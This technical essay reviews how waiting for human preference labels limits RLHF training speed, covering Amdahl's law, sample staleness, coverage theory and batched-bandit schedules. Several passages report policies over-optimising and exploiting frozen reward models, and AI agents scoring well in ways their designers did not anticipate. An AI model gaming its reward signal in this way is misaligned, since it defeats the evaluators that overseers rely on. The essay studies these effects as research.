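Suppose a cycle of labeling and training lasts seven days, four of which are spent waiting for people to finish their work. If faster chips and better software make the other three days of work twice as fast, the cycle takes 5.5 days, a speedup of 1.27 times. If they make it ten times as fast, the cycle takes 4.3 days, a speedup of 1.63 times. Even if the other work took no time, the cycle would still take four days, so the speedup can't exceed 7/4, or 1.75 times.

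This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors at once. If people account for a share h of the original cycle and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

speedup = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/h. In this example, cutting the human part from four days to two would shorten the cycle to five days. That speedup of 1.4 times is more than the team would get from doubling the speed of everything else.

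Llama 2-Chat is a more realistic example. Touvron and colleagues needed 11% to 22% of a week for each PPO run on the largest model. If the whole cycle took a week and each step waited for the one before, running PPO instantly would make the cycle at most 1.28 times as fast. The rest of the week would not all be human time, because Meta also had other training and evaluation to do.

Labeling rounds must run in sequence because nobody can judge the next policy's outputs until that policy exists. People can label the comparisons within a round in parallel, which makes Amdahl's law easy to misapply to labeling. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses the law as an analogy for AI-assisted work in general. In its simplified model, a task consists of many small decisions, and the fraction that requires human judgement creates a serial component that automation can't remove. A batch of 15,000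 comparisons fits this model poorly, since 100 labelers can divide it among themselves.

### Human feedback as a limit on faster AI research

Economists and AI researchers have recently asked whether AI could speed up its own development, and whether slow human work would limit that speedup. Much of this writing is about human labor in general, so its conclusions apply to labelers only indirectly.

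*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI cheaper to run on research tasks it can already do from extending the range of tasks it can do. Cheaper AI alone eventually runs into Baumol effects, where the tasks that nobody has automated limit overall progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise warns that a shortage of human labor could slow algorithmic progress if AI agents can help with only some parts of research. How much it slows depends on whether more of one input can make up for a lack of another, which for preference data means whether a model judge can replace a labeler.

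A rough calculation suggests that waiting for labelers matters much less now than it could later. If a new model takes 180 days to develop, including six rounds of labeling (as for Llama 3) with a two-day delay in each, the delays add up to 12 days. Removing them would make development only 1.07 times as fast. But if everything else became ten times as fast, the project would take 28.8 days, and the delays would make up about 42% of it.

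Labelers would be only one of several things slowing such a project down. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 16 interview transcripts mention possible constraints on autonomous AI research. Limits on computing power came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Two participants thought the difficulty with research ideas was telling good ones from bad ones, which is closer to the problem labelers solve. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, an earlier set of interviews, lists potential bottlenecks that include the time experiments take to run and the difficulty of collecting real-world data.

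Others doubt that slow tasks would stop progress from accelerating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress, if automation advances quickly enough. In an essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that once AI systems outgrow the data people can provide, every step of progress might take 50% longer, but each could still take less time than the one before.

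That argument works for a delay that shrinks along with the rest of the work. Suppose successive steps would take 100, 50 and 25 days. Making each 50% longer gives 150, 75 and 37.5 days, and every step still takes half as long as the last. Adding a fixed four-day wait for labelers gives 104, 54 and 29 days. The difference is small at first, but no step can take less than four days, however fast the other work becomes. To get below that, developers have to change how people take part in the process.

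Training teams can reduce the time lost to labeling by running fewer rounds or overlapping them. In the earlier example, going from 20 rounds to four saved 32 days, but the policy then trains for longer between checks. With several overlapping batches, new labels could arrive every day even if each batch took four days. As training sped up, however, those labels would be for policies further and further behind the current one. If the policy changed ten times as much in a day, the same four-day wait would make the labels ten times as stale.

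Developers can also have model judges make more of the comparisons, and use people to build and check the judges. Forethought expects AI systems to write tests and scoring guides for their own training, with human experts contributing until fairly late in the process. People could do much of this checking while training continues, so it wouldn't have to delay every round. But if a policy can't be used until they finish, the Amdahl calculation should include their checking time as well as labeling time.

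It is uncertain how much of the checking people could hand over to AI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect human evaluation of systems that outperform people to become impossible, or at least too slow to keep up. They suggest using AI to assist people and speed up their feedback, but consider it an open problem to do this while keeping such systems safe. Automated evaluators mostly test for behavior their designers anticipated, and groups of AI agents have already scored well in ways the designers did not anticipate.

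## How fresh the comparisons need to be

Waiting for labelers is worthwhile only if fresh comparisons lead to a better policy. Policies trained on fresh comparisons did better in the 2017 Atari ablation, the 2019 summarization runs and Anthropic's equal-size experiment, but those tests were small or changed several things at once. Other researchers have since run more controlled studies, nearly always with a large model in place of human labelers.

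People often use "online" training to refer to three separate steps. A team can draw new samples from the current policy and score them with an old reward model. It can ask labelers to compare the new samples. It can then retrain the reward model on the labelers' answers, so that they affect what the policy learns. Only the second and third steps require waiting for people.

### A simulated teacher in 2016

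Before RLHF took its present form, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) compared short and long waits for feedback in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* by varying how many answers they collected before each model update. The model answered questions about short stories, such as "Where is Mary?", and a program played the teacher. In the main task, the teacher responded in writing to every answer and gave a numerical reward for half of the correct ones. The feedback trained the policy directly, without a reward model, so new samples and new labels always came together.

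When the model made a single pass over each batch, batch size hardly affected its accuracy. The team then tried much longer waits, collecting a full dataset of feedback, training the model until it stopped improving, and using the new model to collect the next dataset. The table gives the accuracy after each of six rounds.

| Training method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
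| Imitate rewarded answers | 74% | 87% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Predict the teacher's response | 99% | 96% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 29% |
| Predict the response, with balanced data | 99% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Large batches worked, but they could cause a temporary collapse. By the third round, the model that learned from the teacher's written responses was nearly always right, so the next dataset contained almost no corrections. A model trained on that dataset predicted the same response every time. Its mistakes led to new corrections, and it recovered in the following round. Balancing the kinds of response in the training data prevented the collapse.

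The study also collected feedback from real people, but it didn't test timing with them. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote feedback on 10,000 answers in a single batch. Li and colleagues chose a batch because updating the model after each answer would have meant synchronizing the copies that different workers were using.

Waiting for labelers probably did less harm in this task than it does in RLHF, because the model picked from a fixed list of answers and could not start producing new kinds of output.

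### New samples without new labels

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied only where the training samples came from. They used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of people to relabel four public datasets of comparisons. They trained some policies directly on these comparisons. For the others, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used it to judge pairs sampled from the current policy at every step. Both groups used the same loss function. Neither received new labels during training, so both count as offline in the sense used here.

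The policies trained on fresh samples reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, with the largest gaps in summarization and helpfulness. They also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

To find out why, the researchers saved every pair from a fresh-sample run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. This policy was trained on the same responses and judgements as the successful one, in a different order, but did little better than policies trained on the original dataset. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, but performance fell once they were shuffled enough. Training seems to work best on pairs close to what the policy currently generates, though they don't have to come from the latest version.

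A new policy improved only slightly on its starting point when both responses in each training pair came from a policy that had finished training, even though those responses were better than the starting policy's. Pairs that included a response from the starting policy worked better.

Even with fresh samples, the reward model became less accurate during the run as the policy's outputs moved away from those in the original comparisons. With enough training, the policy got worse.

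In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how old the samples can be. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using a 6.7-billion-parameter model in place of human labelers. The reward model never changed. The system generated N batches of 512 samples at once, then updated the policy on one batch at a time. At N = 1, the samples always came from the current policy. At N = 64, a run of 256 updates generated new samples only four times.

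PPO did worse as N increased, although N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. Old samples slowed learning but did not change how much quality the policy gained for a given KL divergence. A version of DPO that samples from the policy during training, as Guo and colleagues had done with a model judge, tolerated old samples best and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. Larger policies also tolerated older samples, and with 2.8 billion parameters even N = 64 gave results close to the best. Larger reward models did not increase this tolerance.

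A team can use this tolerance to save time by generating the next batch while the policy trains on the last one. The samples are then always one update old. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot this way in 38% less time than with samples from the current policy. GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's responses to human-written ones 57.2% of the time with both methods.

More recent methods can train on much older samples. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the learning rate when a few heavily weighted old samples start to dominate an update. They kept training stable with samples up to 128 steps old on mathematics and general reasoning. The method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also uses older samples, and it matches or beats GRPO, a common on-policy algorithm, on competition mathematics and code.

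These figures don't apply to human labels, which train the reward model instead of the policy. None of these experiments varied the age of the comparisons used to train a reward model.

### What a fixed dataset cannot rank

Suppose a starting model writes only two summaries of an article, A and B. Labelers compare them 10,000 times and prefer A 73% of the time, so the reward model learns to score A one point above B. A score of 5 or −5 for a third summary, C, would fit these comparisons equally well, so the reward model can only estimate C's score from its resemblance to A and B. A handful of comparisons between A and C would improve that estimate, while another 10,000 between A and B would not.

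Theorists describe this as a problem of coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it with the ratio π(y|x)/ρ(y|x), which is how many times more likely an output is under a trained policy than under the starting model. Let κ be the largest value this ratio can take, and let ε be the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's outputs. They prove that the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

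κ · √ε

If κ doubles, the error ε must fall to a quarter to give the same guarantee. So a reward model can be accurate on average for the starting model's outputs and still give a poor guarantee for a policy that favors outputs the starting model rarely produces.

Under this result, DPO on a fixed dataset requires κ to be finite for every possible policy. Training with a reward model and a KL penalty requires this only for policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the starting model, if all the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. With scores between −5 and 5 and β at 0.1, that limit is 100.

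Song and colleagues use an example much like the three summaries to prove that DPO can fail. DPO has no separate reward model, but β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] acts as a score for each output. Suppose the scores for A and B are both 0.01 too low. With β at 0.1, the policy then gives A and B a combined probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The remaining 10% must go to C. The fixed comparisons don't include C, so the DPO loss doesn't penalize this. A system that sampled from the policy would soon produce C and apply a huge KL penalty.

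The researchers therefore added such a penalty to DPO, calculated on new, unlabeled samples. They tested it on Reddit summaries, training on existing comparisons and using GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Policy size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | DPO with the added penalty | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
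| 2.8 billion | DPO with the added penalty | 50.5% | 49.0 |

PPO still had a higher win rate, but some of the advantage of "online" training evidently needs no new human judgment at all.

The theorem assumes a fixed reward model, so it does not measure the value of new labels. But it suggests that if labelers compare outputs from a recent policy, that policy replaces the starting model in the ratio, and κ should be smaller for the next stretch of training. Coverage can't explain everything, though, because Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset covered everything the successful policy had been trained on.

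### The case for old comparisons

If the main problem is missing outputs, a team could try to collect a varied dataset at the start and skip the later waits. Some results from Tang and colleagues support this. With a simpler loss, which trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as fresh samples. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares many different models, even the original dataset did about as well. The variety of models may be the reason, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

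Old data also worked better for larger policies. As policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and fresh data narrowed considerably on two of three tasks. The gap between the original datasets and fresh samples narrowed more slowly.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that offline methods need varied, informative comparisons that can be hard to get in advance, so they only move the problem of exploration to data collection. The shuffled dataset, for example, did not exist until another policy had trained on fresh samples.

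Offline collection is more reasonable when a team can get good outputs from a source other than its own policy. The 2020 summarization team had reference summaries written by people, and Meta started with public comparisons of other models' responses.

### Retraining the reward model on new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the full cycle of new samples, new labels and a new reward model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model took the place of human labelers and compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a small reward model and a 410-million-parameter policy.

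In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model no longer collapsed at that point. In one version of the experiment, each reward model was trained on only the latest round's comparisons, which isolates the effect of freshness fairly well. The fourth reward model had no more data than the first, yet the policy trained against it did much better.

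Keeping the comparisons from every round worked even better, although it gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first. Most methods gained little after the third round, and the policies could still exploit the reward model slightly after the fourth. When each round continued training the previous round's policy instead of starting again, the policy often failed to recover once it had learned to exploit an early reward model.

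Wolf and colleagues' setup makes new rounds look more necessary than they would be in a project that keeps its policy close to the starting model. They set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.0001, compared with 0.05 for the final summarization policies of 2020, and their main reward models had only 70 million parameters.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared offline, batched and online collection in one experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model, using a larger model trained on real human feedback in place of human labelers. The larger model chose between responses partly at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model. The batched version trained a new reward model and a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons, while the online version updated both after every 64.

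A fourth version also chose which pairs of responses to have labeled. It generated 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair the labeler would prefer. The system then sent the labeler the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

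All three alternatives did much better than offline collection with the same number of comparisons. The version that chose its questions needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline collection with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons collected this way could match a billion collected offline, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves thousands of times beyond the offline data.

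Freshness accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The best version also chose more informative comparisons for labeling, and both online versions trained the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline version used random pairs. The online versions also needed a small constant added to the training signal to keep their performance from eventually collapsing. The team developed each version by trial and error, so the versions' settings differ too.

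The simulated labeler also answered immediately. With people, collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 would mean waiting for labels about 313 times. At the 2,000 labels an hour and half-hour latency used in the earlier examples, collection would take nearly seven days, compared with just over four for 200,000 offline comparisons. If each batch took an extra two days to come back, online collection would take more than 600 days and offline collection about six. The online method would save the cost of 180,000 labels, but it could easily take longer. Keeping several batches open at once would shorten the schedule but make the labels staler, and the experiment does not show how much of the saving would remain.

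### How few updates could be enough

A result about bandit problems suggests that a team might need very few updates. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. In the batched version, the learner sees its rewards only at the end of each batch of choices. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues showed in *Batched Bandit Problems* (2016) that, with two options, a learner with only a handful of batches can keep its regret nearly as low as one that updates after every choice.

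The reason is that small differences take many trials to detect but cost little in the meantime. After t trials, the learner can detect a difference in average reward of about 1/√t. If it still can't tell the options apart, the wrong choice costs at most about that much per trial. A batch that runs from trial t to trial t′ therefore costs at most about t′/√t in total. The first batch can cost as much as its own length, since the learner knows nothing yet. The best schedule makes these costs equal. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, M batches over T trials then give a worst-case regret of about

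T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

For a million trials, this gives:

| Number of batches | Approximate worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| Update after every trial | 1,000 |

With four batches, the updates come after about 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 trials. The early updates are close together because they help the learner most. The Atari and GPT-2 schedules also had a higher rate of label requests at the start, though for different reasons.

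These guarantees assume that each option's average reward stays the same, that the learner can try both options in the first batch, and that the total number of trials is known in advance. A language model has too many possible outputs to try them all. The first batch may leave out the best kind of answer, such as summary C, and the reward model then has to estimate its value from other answers.

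Long batches are also riskier in RLHF than in bandit problems. Between updates, a bandit learner keeps choosing among options it has already tried, so its loss per trial stays limited. If a policy over-optimizes a frozen reward model, its losses can keep growing as the batch goes on. Another difference is that regret counts every poor choice made during learning, whereas a developer mostly cares about how good the final policy is.

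Some theorists have built bandit models closer to RLHF. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, choose comparisons to measure the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. They prove that regret over T comparisons grows no faster than about T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a setting that balances higher reward against distribution shift. When β is 1, the bound is about T^(2/3), so halving the bound on average regret per comparison takes about eight times as many comparisons. Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use past comparisons to find uncertain regions and give the policy a bonus for exploring them. Their guarantee is tighter when the task is easier.

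Both methods aim to get more from each comparison, which doesn't necessarily reduce the number of waits for labelers. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to reducing the waits, with "lazy updates" that reduce the work for human annotators.

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gains faded after three rounds, much like those in the bandit table, but the similarity may be a coincidence. Their rounds were all the same size, and their policies could still exploit the fourth reward model. A team might need fewer rounds with a stronger KL penalty, or more if its policy keeps learning new kinds of task.
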